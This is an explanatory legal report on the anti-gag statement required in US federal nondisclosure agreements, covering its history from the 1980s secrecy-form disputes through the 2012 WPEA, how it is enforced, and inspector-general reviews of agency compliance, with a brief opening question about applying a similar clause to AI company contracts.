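# Anti-gag statements in US government nondisclosure agreements, and whether AI company contracts should carry one

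## What is the anti-gag statement, and why did Congress require it?

The anti-gag statement is two sentences that US law requires in every nondisclosure policy, form or agreement of the federal government. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract or signed form in which a person promises to keep certain information confidential. Under the statement, that promise does not change the signer's existing legal rights and duties, including the right to report wrongdoing to Congress and to government watchdogs. Congress set the wording in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (WPEA). For more than two decades before that, earlier versions of the rule had depended on yearly spending laws.

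Under the statement's first sentence, the agreement is consistent with existing statutes and executive orders (the president's formal directives to the executive branch) on four subjects, and does not replace or alter any obligation, right or liability they create for employees. The first subject is classified information, which officials keep secret because its release could damage national security. This item preserves duties more than rights, because signing the agreement does not reduce an employee's existing liability for leaking secrets. The second subject is communications to Congress. The third is reports to an inspector general about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste of money, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The fourth is any other whistleblower protection.

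The second sentence makes the definitions, rights, obligations and penalties in the underlying laws part of the agreement. Where the agreement and those laws differ, the laws control.

The two sentences tell employees, in the agreement itself, that other laws limit their promise of secrecy. They don't create a right to report anything. Signing doesn't change whether an employee has the right to give a particular secret to a particular member of Congress.

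The bodies that receive such reports have different powers. Members of Congress and their committees can question officials, hold hearings, change the law or withhold money. An inspector general (IG) audits a federal agency from within and investigates reports of wrongdoing. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is a separate agency that takes whistleblower reports from federal employees and can require the head of the agency concerned to investigate them. It also investigates retaliation and can seek discipline for the managers responsible. The 2012 text covered the OSC only through the catch-all, but a later amendment added it by name beside the inspector general.

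The best-known federal NDA is Standard Form 312 (SF-312), which government employees and contractors sign before they get access to classified information. Form 4414 is the equivalent for sensitive compartmented information, which is classified information about intelligence sources and methods that agencies control more tightly. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act Anti-Gag Language*, from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees in environmental work, reprints section 115 of the WPEA. In that section, Congress named both forms and applied the requirement to any other government nondisclosure policy, form or agreement, including confidentiality forms in offices that hold no classified papers.

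Employees of AI companies also sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover facts that a regulator or legislator may need to know, such as safety test results. Since the 2024 public dispute over OpenAI's agreements with departing staff, the question has been whether these private contracts should carry a similar statement, and which legal rights it could refer to.

### The secrecy forms of the 1980s

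Presidents have run the classification system through executive orders since the Truman administration, relying mainly on their constitutional authority rather than statute. At first, it was mostly the intelligence agencies that used signed secrecy agreements. The CIA had long required them, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced one against a former employee. In 1981 the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, issued Form 4193, a secrecy agreement for everyone with access to sensitive compartmented information.

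President Reagan extended the practice to the whole executive branch. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Appellees*, filed with the Supreme Court in February 1989, he set up a task force in 1982 after a series of leaks and adopted its recommendations on 11 March 1983 in National Security Decision Directive 84. The directive made a signed NDA a condition of access to any classified information. That September, Steven Garfinkel issued Standard Form 189 (SF-189) as director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which prescribes the government's forms for handling secrets. Signers promised never to divulge classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and acknowledged that a breach could cost them their security clearance, their position or their job.

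By the end of 1987, about 2.5 million current and former government employees had signed the form, according to *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreements* (Rodrigues, 1988), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of Congress's audit office. Another 1.1 million employees of defence contractors had until the end of 1988 to sign a parallel version.

The problem was the word "classifiable", which neither SF-189 nor Form 4193 explained. SF-189 defined classified information as information that was "either classified or classifiable" under the president's rules, and Form 4193 had similar wording. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. United States* (1988), Oliver Gasch, a federal trial judge in Washington, considered how an employee might reasonably read the word. The broadest reading covered anything that an authorised official would have classified on examining it, including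 material that nobody thought secret until its release alarmed the executive branch. Garfinkel himself had apparently conceded that "arguably it could mean anything", a remark that Gasch took from a congressman's letter of June 1987.

An employee who wanted to show a congressional office an unmarked memo about a failing weapons programme could check whether it bore a classification stamp, but not whether an official might classify it later. Critics in Congress and the federal unions feared that an agency could punish a whistleblower by classifying information after its disclosure.

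Some employees refused to sign SF-189. The best known was A. Ernest Fitzgerald, who refused in 1987. As an Air Force cost analyst, he had told Congress in 1968 about huge overruns on the C-5A transport plane. The National Federation of Federal Employees sued on 17 August 1987 to stop the use of the form. The American Federation of Government Employees sued two weeks later, together with three individuals who had signed one of the agreements or been ordered to. Senators Grassley, Pryor and Proxmire and four members of the House joined the first suit as friends of the court, according to the government's *Motion to Dismiss* (Bolton, Stephens, Anderson and colleagues, 1988).

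The Department of Justice described Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, as a leading critic in Congress of the word "classifiable". He first tried to settle the matter by proposing a definition. Garfinkel had published two clarifications in August 1987, and on 21 December he published a third, which the Department said was identical to one Grassley had proposed. It limited "classifiable" to classified information that bore no marking, such as speech, and unclassified information that met the standards for classification and was already being considered for it. A signer would be liable for disclosing the unclassified kind only if he or she knew, or reasonably should have known, of its status.

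The new definition did not apply to Form 4193, because the Director of Central Intelligence never adopted it. And most people who had signed SF-189 had no reason to read the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, where Garfinkel had published the definition.

### Congress cuts off the money

One day after Garfinkel published his third definition, Congress enacted the rider most closely associated with Grassley. An appropriations rider is a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law. This one, section 630, was part of a 450-page law that funded the whole government for fiscal year 1988. Talks with the executive branch had failed by then, as Patti Goldman, the lawyer for the forms' challengers, told the Supreme Court at oral argument in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989).

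The full text of the rider appears in the Supreme Court's *American Foreign Service Assn. v. Garfinkel* (1989), the opinion that followed a month after the argument. No agency could spend money that year to implement or enforce SF-189, Form 4193 or any other NDA that had one of five features:

- It covered information other than what was marked as classified, what the employee knew to be classified, or what the employee knew to be in the middle of a classification decision.
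- It contained the word "classifiable".
- It obstructed anyone's right to communicate securely with members of Congress, for instance by requiring written permission beforehand.
- It interfered with Congress's right to obtain information from the executive branch in a secure manner.
- It imposed obligations, or invoked remedies, inconsistent with statute.

Every other part of an agreement stayed enforceable. The rider listed features that an NDA must not have, but it did not yet require any agency to add a statement of employees' rights.

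Compliance was uneven from the start. ISOO told agencies on 29 December to stop using SF-189, but Rodrigues reported that eighteen agencies collected about 43,000 more signatures on it between 22 December and the end of March, and that the Army did not know how many it had collected. The Defense Department did not tell its contractors to stop until 22 March.

The intelligence agencies instead kept using Form 4193 but attached a paragraph saying they would implement and enforce the agreement consistently with section 630 "and other applicable law". This paragraph resembles the later anti-gag statement in form. It was a savings clause, a general assurance that a contract yields to the law. It did not name any right or any recipient of reports, so a signer learned little from it without looking up the spending law. In May 1988, Gasch wrote in his ruling that the paragraph probably fell short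 of what Congress had ordered, since the rider had banned the numbered form outright. By then, the Director of Central Intelligence had replaced Form 4193 with Form 4355, which left out "classifiable".

### The constitutional challenge

The American Foreign Service Association, a professional body and union for US diplomats, sued in February 1988 to make the executive branch obey the rider, section 630. Seven members of Congress joined the suit. The government argued that if the forms conflicted with the rider, the rider was invalid because it intruded on the president's constitutional powers. Gasch agreed. On 27 May 1988, he assumed that the agencies had violated the rider and held it unconstitutional.

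Two months later the judge decided the unions' own suits, and the employees did better. He held that "classifiable", if left undefined, was too vague to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but that Garfinkel's definition would fix this. The judge ordered agencies either to tell each signer the definition or to drop the penalties for disclosing "classifiable" information. On 29 September 1988 Garfinkel replaced SF-189 with SF-312. The new form covered marked and unmarked classified information and information awaiting a classification decision, and it required signers who were in doubt to ask an official before disclosing anything.

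That same month Congress renewed the rider for another year in identical words. Reagan signed the law but said he would treat the rider as having no force unless the Supreme Court reversed Gasch's ruling.

The executive branch argued from the chain of command. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the nation's representative abroad, and officials who handle secrets do so on his behalf. The Department of Justice argued that he must therefore be able to decide who sees a secret, and that Congress can no more let a junior employee make the final decision on disclosure than it can let a junior officer make the final decision on a military matter. The Department relied heavily on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court had just written that the president's authority over classified information "exists quite apart from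 any explicit congressional grant". It also cited George Washington's refusal to give the House his papers on the Jay Treaty with Britain.

The Department of Justice made a practical argument as well as the constitutional one. Under the president's rules, even cabinet secretaries see a secret only if they need it for their work. The Department contended that this control would disappear if any employee could take any secret to any of the 535 members of Congress. It added that Congress already got plenty of information through official routes, such as the 66 classified briefings the CIA gave to members and the 711 it gave to their staff in 1988. This last point is weaker than it looks, because an agency decides what goes into its own briefings and whistleblowers tend to report what the agency would leave out.

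No one showed that the forms had reduced leaks. Rodrigues said agencies had reported 328 unauthorised disclosures in the five years to 1982 and 500 in the five years from 1983, when the new regime was in force. The increase does not show that the forms failed, because the 1983 directive also ordered agencies to record and report leaks more carefully.

Congress answered that it cannot legislate or conduct oversight without information. Goldman told the justices that Congress had been troubled by the vague word in the agreements and by the requirement that employees get permission before disclosing classified information to its members. That requirement threatened to cut Congress off from facts it needed to legislate. She also said Gasch was wrong to treat national security as the president's exclusive province, because the Constitution gives Congress powers in that field too, including the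 powers to declare war, raise armies and control spending. A court should therefore, she argued, ask for evidence that the rider impaired the president's work, rather than presume that any rule from Congress must do so.

The two sides also disagreed over careless disclosure. The rider referred to information "known by the employee" to be classified, while ISOO's regulation also covered employees who reasonably should have known. The Department of Justice argued that a careless leak could do as much damage as a deliberate one, and that an employee in doubt only had to ask. Goldman replied that Congress had both standards before it and chose actual knowledge. She said a duty to ask whenever in doubt would deter people from disclosing a great deal of unclassified information.

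All parties agreed on the point that matters most for the later anti-gag statement, which is that the rider gave employees no new right to take secrets to Congress. It only preserved whatever rights they had from other sources, such as the First Amendment or the statute that protects federal employees' right to petition Congress (5 U.S.C. § 7211). The challengers expressly did not ask the Court to settle how far those rights extended to classified material. On this part of the case, they wanted only an order requiring the government to notify signers that the forms left those rights intact. The Department of Justice objected that section 630 did not require notice. The litigants had in effect narrowed a dispute between two branches of government to whether employees should receive a reminder of their existing rights, which is what the anti-gag statement provides.

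In an unsigned opinion of 18 April 1989, the Supreme Court declined to decide the constitutional question. The Court noted that since Gasch's decision the government had removed "classifiable" from the forms and notified current employees of the change, which ended that dispute for them. Three questions remained: whether former employees should also get individual notice, whether the "reasonably should have known" standard was consistent with the rider, and whether the part of the case about Congress was ready for decision, given that nobody had identified an employee whom the forms had stopped from speaking to a member. The Court set aside Gasch's judgment, returned the three questions to him, and told him to reach the constitutional issue only if he could not reconcile the forms with the statute.

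That erased the ruling against the rider but did not endorse the rider. In October 1989, the D.C. Circuit sent the unions' cases back to the trial court on the same terms (*American Federation of Government Employees v. Garfinkel*). By March 1990, only one plaintiff was pressing a claim, on a single legal theory (Gasch, 1990, *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Garfinkel*).

The executive branch's objection was narrower than the anti-gag rule later became. The Department of Justice said it was not challenging statutes that govern the release of unclassified documents, such as the Freedom of Information Act. Its reasoning is relevant to SF-312 and Form 4414, but it offers little support to an agency that wants to keep an employee from telling Congress about wasted money or an unsafe building.

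### From yearly rider to permanent law

Congress kept renewing the rider in its spending laws and later changed what it required. The texts for fiscal years 1988 and 1989 list forbidden features and contain no wording for agencies to copy. By 2012, an agency could not spend money on an NDA unless it expressly stated employees' rights. *Prohibited Personnel Practice 13*, from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals against discipline, quotes the Senate committee's account of this restriction. The committee dated the "anti-gag provision" to 1988, which is when the series of riders began, but the required statement was added later.

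The change from banning bad clauses to requiring a statement matters because a ban protects employees only if somebody reads each agency's forms and objects to them, which the employees signing those forms don't see. With a required statement, employees can read the limits of their promise in the agreement itself, and anyone can check whether the statement is there.

Congress made the requirement permanent for most agencies in the WPEA, which became law on 27 November 2012. In passages quoted by the MSPB, the Senate committee said it aimed to "institutionalize" the provision and make it enforceable. A rider lapses with the fiscal year unless Congress renews it, and because it applies to an agency's budget, it gives an employee no obvious remedy. Under the WPEA, implementing or enforcing an NDA that lacks the statement is a prohibited personnel practice, one of the listed acts that federal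 managers may not commit against employees. Congress exempted the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies from that part of the law, but not from the separate instruction in section 115 about the government's forms.

Congress also changed the wording in the WPEA. The rider had required agencies to name particular statutes, including the Whistleblower Protection Act and the Lloyd-LaFollette Act, the 1912 law behind federal employees' right to petition Congress. Congress replaced that list with the general reference to four subjects, and told agencies to post the statement on their websites along with the specific list of controlling laws. The shorter text does not go out of date when a statute changes, but readers now have to find the website to learn which laws protect a report.

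*Garfinkel* left open what the government owed to former employees who had signed the old forms, and the Department of Justice had objected that tracking them down would be burdensome. For agreements older than the WPEA, Congress let an agency continue enforcement against a current employee if it gave that employee notice of the statement, and against a former employee if it posted the statement on its website.

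Shortly after the WPEA took effect, the MSPB looked for precedential decisions, either its own or those of the appeals court above it, in which an employee claimed that an NDA had prevented him or her from reporting wrongdoing. It found none. The absence of cases does not show that the rider had worked or that the forms had never silenced anyone. People who stay quiet because of a form they signed do not bring cases about it, and the rider would have given them little basis for one.

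## How does the rule work in law?

Congress now enforces the anti-gag rule through the permanent list of prohibited personnel practices in federal employment law and through the yearly appropriations rider. Both cover most federal employees. The employment law excludes the FBI, the NSA and several other intelligence bodies, and their staff have much less recourse when an agency ignores the rule.

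### The employment law

The employment law is section 2302(b)(13) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*. It applies to officials with authority over personnel actions, such as appointments, discipline, transfers and pay. These officials may not implement or enforce a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement that breaks either of two rules.

Subparagraph (A), the original rule from 2012, requires the NDA to contain the statement. Subparagraph (B), which dates from 1 January 2021, forbids an NDA that prohibits or restricts employees or job applicants from telling Congress, the Special Counsel, an inspector general or an agency's own investigators about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public.

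An NDA can satisfy one rule and break the other. Suppose a form has the full statement on its last page, but its first page requires staff to clear any contact with the inspector general through the agency's lawyers. That form complies with (A) and very probably violates (B). Before 2021, an agency could satisfy § 2302(b)(13) by adding the statement below almost any clause, even if the two conflicted and signers had to work out which one applied.

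Neither rule depends on motive, so an official who copies an old template without reading it has implemented a defective form just as much as one who wants to silence somebody.

Congress did not define "policy", "form" or "agreement", and agencies restrict speech in many ways besides contracts. The Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements* (2025) used the words' everyday meanings. It treated a policy as something that guides decisions, a form as a document with fields for the employee to fill in, and an agreement as a document that binds the parties to confidentiality. It did not cover settlement agreements between employees and the Department, although the Merit Systems Protection Board had predicted, soon after the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act took effect, that the Board would have to decide whether a settlement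 with a confidentiality clause needs the statement.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) reads the rule broadly. In an information sheet, *Nondisclosure Forms, Policies & Agreements*, it advises supervisors that their instructions can amount to informal policies, so an email telling staff not to disclose something must include the statement. Its examples of conduct that may break the law include a supervisor telling employees that contacting the federal workplace safety agency is like sabotage and will be punished, and a manager disciplining an employee for ignoring the chain of command after the employee raises a concern at an all-hands meeting.

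The recipients Congress named in subparagraph (B) do not include an outside safety regulator or a room full of colleagues. The OSC presumably relies on the phrase "any other whistleblower protection" at the end of that provision. It warns that the sheet is guidance, not legal authority, and a tribunal could well read the text more narrowly.

### The spending-law rider

The current rider, section 743 of Division E of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, bars agencies from using money from that law or any other to implement or enforce SF-312, Form 4414 or any other NDA that lacks the statement. It requires the same wording as subparagraph (A) but has no equivalent of subparagraph (B).

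Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September. A stopgap law funds the government at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, according to *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (National Association of Counties, 2026). Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's conditions as well as its funding, so section 743 should still bind agencies in early December. Congress will have to renew it for 2027.

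Section 743 has a special rule for people who work on intelligence activities without being government employees. Their NDAs may have terms suited to the particular activity instead of the statement. At a minimum, such an NDA must forbid unauthorised disclosure of classified information. It must also make clear that the signer may still tell Congress, an authorised agency official or the Department of Justice what is essential to reporting a substantial violation of law. That assurance is narrower than the one employees get, since it leaves out waste and mismanagement that break no law. (Congress has a separate rule for the confidentiality agreements of federal contractors.)

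### Which employers each law covers

Section 2302 has its own definition of "agency", with a list of exclusions. Coverage under section 743 depends on whether appropriated money pays for implementing or enforcing the NDA.

| Employer | § 2302(b)(13) | Section 743 rider |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and most other executive agencies | Yes | Yes |
| FBI | No | Yes |
| CIA, NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | No | Yes |
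| Other bodies that mainly do foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | No, if the president has excluded them | Yes |
| Government Accountability Office | No | Yes |
| Government corporations | No | Only when they use appropriated money |

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General wrote that the FBI is outside § 2302 but may not spend appropriated funds on an NDA that lacks the anti-gag statement. The NSA Office of the Inspector General reached the same conclusion about the NSA in *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026).

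Even inside a covered agency, § 2302 does not protect people in confidential or policy-making jobs that are exempt from competitive hiring, and the president can exclude other positions. In the WPEA, Congress gave Transportation Security Administration staff the protections of § 2302 against discrimination and retaliation, but did not extend paragraph (13) to them.

Section 115 of the WPEA has no list of excluded agencies. Read literally, it covers the NSA permanently, even without a rider. However, the NSA's inspector general did not rely on it and treated the spending laws as the reason the requirement binds the agency.

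Section 115 also has a milder sanction. If an NDA lacks the statement, an agency is barred from enforcing it only "to the extent" that it is inconsistent with the statement, and the rest stays enforceable. Section 2302(b)(13) and the rider contain no such limit, so on their face they bar enforcement of any part of an NDA that lacks the statement.

Suppose an employee signs a form without the statement and then sells a classified document to a foreign company. The agency could still enforce the form under section 115, because the statement preserves the duty to protect classified information, but a manager who enforced it would commit a prohibited personnel practice under § 2302(b)(13). In practice, the employee would gain little from this, because the government could act under the secrecy laws without using the form.

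### Changes in wording, online posting and older agreements

When Congress added the OSC to the statement in 2021, it did not change section 115, which still has the 2012 wording. A form copied from section 115 today therefore does not meet the requirements of § 2302(b)(13).

Inspectors general disagree about whether the missing words matter. The Department of Justice's inspector general treated documents with the earlier wording as needing an update. The NSA's inspector general excused them, reasoning that the OSC has no jurisdiction over disclosures of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information. This has some merit, because a form should not send people to an office that cannot take their report. But section 743 prescribes the same wording for the NSA as for everyone else.

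Agencies must post the statement and its list of controlling laws on a web page, but the page can be out of date. A Department of Energy page, *Whistleblower Protection and Nondisclosure Agreements*, still shows the wording without the OSC, and its list of laws is current as of 14 March 2013. Three of the seven entries protect federal employees who contact Congress, members of the armed forces who do the same, and whistleblowers generally. The other four concern classification, the identities of secret agents, and disclosures that could harm national security. The list omits § 2302(b)(9), which protects people who give information to an inspector general.

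For agreements made before 27 December 2012, when the WPEA took effect, agencies can notify current employees and post a notice online for former ones instead of getting new signatures. The MSPB noted that it had not yet decided what status these exceptions have, given that Congress put them in a note to § 2302 rather than in the section itself.

The rider has a different test for older agreements. Under section 743, they stay enforceable if they met the requirements in force when the employee signed them, but agreements from fiscal year 2014 must also have wording substantially similar to the current statement. For example, a 2011 SF-312 that named all the statutes Congress then required is still enforceable under the rider without changes, but a department covered by § 2302 must also give the signer notice.

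Section 743 allows an agency to keep using a form that an employee signed in 2016 with the wording of the time, but the notes to § 2302 make an exception only for agreements older than the WPEA. A cautious agency would therefore replace the form with one that mentions the OSC.

### What the statement leaves unchanged

The statement creates no rights of its own, so a signer who relies on it still has to meet the conditions of the laws it refers to. For most federal employees, the main one is § 2302(b)(8), which bans retaliation against an employee who discloses information that he or she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste of money, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reach it.

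How far the protection goes depends on who receives the information:

- **The press, or anyone else.** The law protects the disclosure only if no law specifically prohibits it and no executive order requires secrecy for the sake of national defence or foreign affairs.
- **The OSC, an inspector general, or an official whom the agency head has chosen to take reports.** Those two restrictions do not apply, so a report can include classified information if the employee delivers it lawfully.
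- **Congress.** Since 2019, the text has expressly protected disclosures of unclassified information. It protects classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

The statement changes none of this, so an employee who gives a classified report to a newspaper cannot use the statement as a defence. It also does not authorise a colleague, a lawyer or a congressional aide to see a secret document.

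A reader could also think the statement gives more protection than the law does. It refers to reporting "mismanagement", but § 2302(b)(8) has required mismanagement to be gross since 1989. An employee who reports ordinary mismanagement to an inspector general is still protected, because § 2302(b)(9)(C) covers people who lawfully give information to an inspector general or the OSC, however minor the problem. Neither provision protects an employee who takes the same case to a journalist.

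### Remedies on paper

An employee who thinks that a manager has violated § 2302(b)(13) starts by filing a complaint with the OSC. In *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit set out the next steps. The OSC has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a prohibited personnel practice has occurred. If there are, it reports this to the head of the agency, the MSPB and the government's personnel office, and the agency gets a chance to fix the problem. If the agency doesn't, the OSC may petition the MSPB to order corrective action, but the employee cannot compel the OSC to do so.

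The obvious way to correct a defective form is to add the statement and tell the people who signed. If the employee suffered a loss, the MSPB can also award compensatory damages and reasonable, foreseeable consequential damages. If the agency opened an investigation of the employee in retaliation for a disclosure, the award can also include the employee's costs from that investigation.

The OSC can separately ask the MSPB to discipline the manager. Under the WPEA, the MSPB can order dismissal, demotion, suspension, a reprimand, a ban on federal employment for up to five years, a fine of up to $1,000, or any combination of these. To discipline a manager for retaliation, the MSPB must first find that the employee's protected activity was a significant motivating factor in the manager's decision. Congress set no such condition for a charge under paragraph (13).

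Employees cannot take a claim under paragraph (13) to the MSPB on their own. Congress gave them an individual right of action, meaning a right to bring their own case, for retaliation under paragraph (8) and most of paragraph (9), but did not extend it to paragraph (13) when it created that paragraph in the WPEA. The MSPB explained that an employee can raise a defective NDA only as an affirmative defence, meaning a reason to overturn another action that the MSPB can already review. Such actions include dismissals, demotions, pay cuts and suspensions of more than 14 days. An employee who has only had to sign a defective NDA has nothing to appeal and depends on the OSC.

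There is one way around this, because in the WPEA Congress also added the implementation or enforcement of an NDA to the list of personnel actions. If a manager makes an employee sign an NDA because the employee reported wrongdoing, the NDA is an act of retaliation, and the employee can challenge it without bringing any other claim. It would not matter whether the NDA had the statement, but the employee would have to show why the manager imposed it.

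A challenge to a federal gag policy normally cannot go straight to an ordinary federal court. The Fourth Circuit case began in 2020, when the immigration judges' association challenged a Department of Justice policy that requires judges to get permission before speaking publicly about immigration. The association relied on the First and Fifth Amendments rather than § 2302(b)(13). The court held that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 ordinarily sends such disputes through the OSC and the MSPB, even if they involve constitutional rights and even if the agency has not yet enforced the policy.

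The Fourth Circuit nonetheless revived the lawsuit in June 2025. It reasoned that Congress had kept these claims out of court assuming that the OSC and the MSPB would be independent and functioning, and it told the trial court to examine whether they still were. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on procedural grounds in May 2026, as Government Executive reported in *Supreme Court rejects lower court bid to review immigration judge gag order* (2026). The Fourth Circuit then dismissed the case without ruling on free speech, according to *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Challenge to Government Policy Silencing Immigration Judges*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the judges. The association can still bring its claims through the administrative route.

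The MSPB had issued no decisions applying § 2302(b)(13) itself when it described the provision soon after the WPEA took effect. The two inspectors general cite no later ruling in their 2025 and 2026 reviews, and neither does the OSC in its information sheet. The text and the OSC's guidance are therefore the main sources on how the law treats settlements, oral instructions and partly defective forms.

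The rider gives an employee even less recourse. Section 743 contains no complaint procedure, no damages and no penalty for the manager. An employee can argue that the agency cannot lawfully spend money to enforce the NDA, and can ask an inspector general or a member of Congress to take up that argument.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has an ordinary career job testing software for a civilian department. Her manager has her sign a form promising not to discuss test results with anyone outside the testing team. The form lacks the anti-gag statement. She discovers that the department has paid millions of dollars for a system it knows does not work, and reports this to the inspector general. The manager suspends her for 30 days for breaking the promise.

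She has two separate complaints, and the first is about the form. The manager violated subparagraph (A) by having her sign it and again by punishing her under it. The form also violates subparagraph (B), because a promise to tell nobody outside the team bars her from telling the inspector general. She can take this complaint to the OSC, which can seek a corrected form and discipline for the manager.

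Because her suspension is for 30 days, she can also appeal to the MSPB and argue in her defence that the department was enforcing an unlawful NDA. If the manager had suspended her for ten days, she could not appeal there, and her complaint about the form would depend entirely on the OSC.

Her second complaint, about retaliation, is stronger. Paragraph (8) protects her report if she reasonably believed that it showed gross waste, and paragraph (9)(C) protects her for giving information to an inspector general whether or not she believed that. She must go to the OSC first, but if it does not take up her case, she can bring it to the MSPB herself. She would have the same claim if the form had contained the statement word for word, or if she had never signed a form. However, the missing statement may have affected her earlier decision about whether to report.

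If the manager gave poor teamwork as the reason for the suspension and never mentioned the form, the employee would struggle to show that he had enforced it. He would still have implemented the form by having her sign it, but correcting it would not give her back a month's pay, and to recover that she would need to prove retaliation.

Now suppose that she does the same work at the NSA. This example is close to a real case. In 2026, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's NDA for people who test its systems did not mention whistleblower protections. Her form breaks the rider, so the NSA may not spend money to implement or enforce the form. But § 2302 does not apply to the NSA, so she cannot use paragraph (13) before the OSC or the MSPB, and no manager risks the WPEA's penalties for using the form.

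She also loses the protections of paragraphs (8) and (9). Her protection against reprisal comes from a separate statute for intelligence employees, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, which Congress left to the president to enforce. She has no claim to damages for the defect in the form. She can report it to the inspector general, who can recommend a correction but cannot order one. In the real case, the inspector general recommended that the NSA revise all its forms, and the agency agreed.

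## How many agencies' agreements carry the statement?

Nobody has counted every federal NDA, so the share that carries the anti-gag statement is unknown. The best evidence is a survey of 15 departments that Senator Grassley published in 2014 and a set of reviews he requested from inspectors general in 2024. By January 2026 they had finished 45 reviews, and in 39 of them the agency did not fully comply. SF-312 and Form 4414 carry the current text. The gaps are largely in documents that agencies and their offices wrote themselves, for work such as scoring grant applications or supervising tests.

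### The 2014 scorecard

In 2013, the first year of the WPEA, Grassley asked 15 executive departments whether their NDAs included the statement, and published the results in April 2014. Grassley (2026) summarised them in a letter to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy. Only the Treasury had documented full implementation. Eight had documented partial implementation, two could not document any, and four never replied, including the Department of Justice.

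Departments also earned higher final grades for prompt and complete answers, so the grades partly measured how well a department handled a senator's request. The four departments that did not answer may have had good or bad forms. Even the Treasury's grade depended on what it could document about itself.

Later reviews give reason to doubt such assurances. In August 2014 the Department of Education (2014) told Grassley that it complied fully, and enclosed its two standard NDAs, SF-312 and a template for confidential information. The Department's inspector general later found, in *U.S. Department of Education's Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements*, that the Department did not include the statement as the law requires. Both could have been right when they wrote, because Congress changed the wording in 2021 and officials at headquarters can vouch only for the forms they know about.

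Inspectors examined 22 NDAs signed between 2018 and 2024 at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which is part of the Treasury, and found the complete statement in none of them. Either the Treasury never brought those forms into compliance, or they fell out of compliance within a few years.

### The reviews since 2024

On 11 March 2024, Grassley (2024) wrote to inspectors general across the government, including those of small bodies such as AmeriCorps and the Appalachian Regional Commission. He complained of "a growing trend" of agencies using NDAs without the statement. Nobody had measured the same agencies twice by the same method, so there was no good evidence of a trend. His own scorecard suggests that most departments had never complied fully.

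He asked each inspector general to review every nondisclosure policy, form, agreement and related document specific to the agency. He did not define those terms or prescribe a method, and the inspectors general used very different methods.

A year later, Grassley told the Senate in *Sunshine Week* (2025) that inspectors general had completed 36 reviews. Thirty had found noncompliance, and 26 agencies had corrected their documents or were doing so. The fullest count is from 8 January 2026, when Grassley reported in *Grassley Outlines Successful Efforts to Ensure Agency Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2026) on all 74 inspectors general he said he had asked, though he has also given the number as 76. Forty-five had finished their reviews, and six of these reported full compliance.

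That leaves 39 agencies, or 87% of those reviewed, with some defect. Twenty-two had updated their documents, ten had agreed to update them but had not yet done so, and the inspector general did not say whether the other seven would act. Grassley also mentioned six agencies whose corrections were still under way. These six must overlap with the other groups, which already add up to 39.

The March 2025 figures also imply that six agencies were compliant. If Grassley counted the same way both times, all nine reviews completed in between found problems. His June 2026 letter to OPM has no newer total.

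Twenty-nine inspectors general had not completed a review by January 2026. Seven were considering or planning one, eight answered that the law did not apply to their agency, and 14, including those of the CIA and the Export-Import Bank, gave no substantive reply. These agencies may comply better or worse than the rest. Even if they all complied fully, 39 of the 74 agencies, more than half, would still have fallen short.

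Grassley did not name the eight agencies that claimed to be outside the law, and said he was checking whether they were right. Some may be exempt from § 2302 but still bound by the spending-law rider. Government corporations are the clearest gap. Grassley said on National Whistleblower Day in 2026 that he had introduced a bill to extend the rule to their employees.

All of these totals come from a pass-or-fail test. An agency with a single outdated form fails just as one that has never used the statement does, so the totals measure how common defects are but not how bad they are.

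### Inside the agencies

The office of inspector general (OIG) at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reviewed two policies, two blank forms and 13 signed agreements, and found the statement in none of them (*Nondisclosure Agreements' Incorporation of Whistleblower Protections*, 2024). All 13 agreements were signed copies of the two forms, so the review covered only two different agreement texts. Staff signed one form to get data from government-sponsored mortgage companies for fair-lending reviews, and the other to evaluate applications for fair-housing grants.

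HUD's employees did have some notice of their whistleblower rights. The policy at Ginnie Mae, HUD's mortgage-securities arm, already told staff that they could report to the inspector general or any other government agency. The HUD-wide policy had a vaguer line about leaving existing whistleblower protections unchanged. Both failed because they lacked the particular wording the law requires, but Ginnie Mae's version was arguably clearer than the required statement for an employee deciding whether to call the inspector general.

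In *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve Compliance With the Anti-Gag Provision* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined 22 signed IRS NDAs and found that none had the full statement. Seventeen made no reference to it and five had part of it. The IRS estimated that 500 to 1,000 employees and about 6,000 contractors sign NDAs each year, and TIGTA concluded that these nearly 7,000 agreements a year might be unenforceable.

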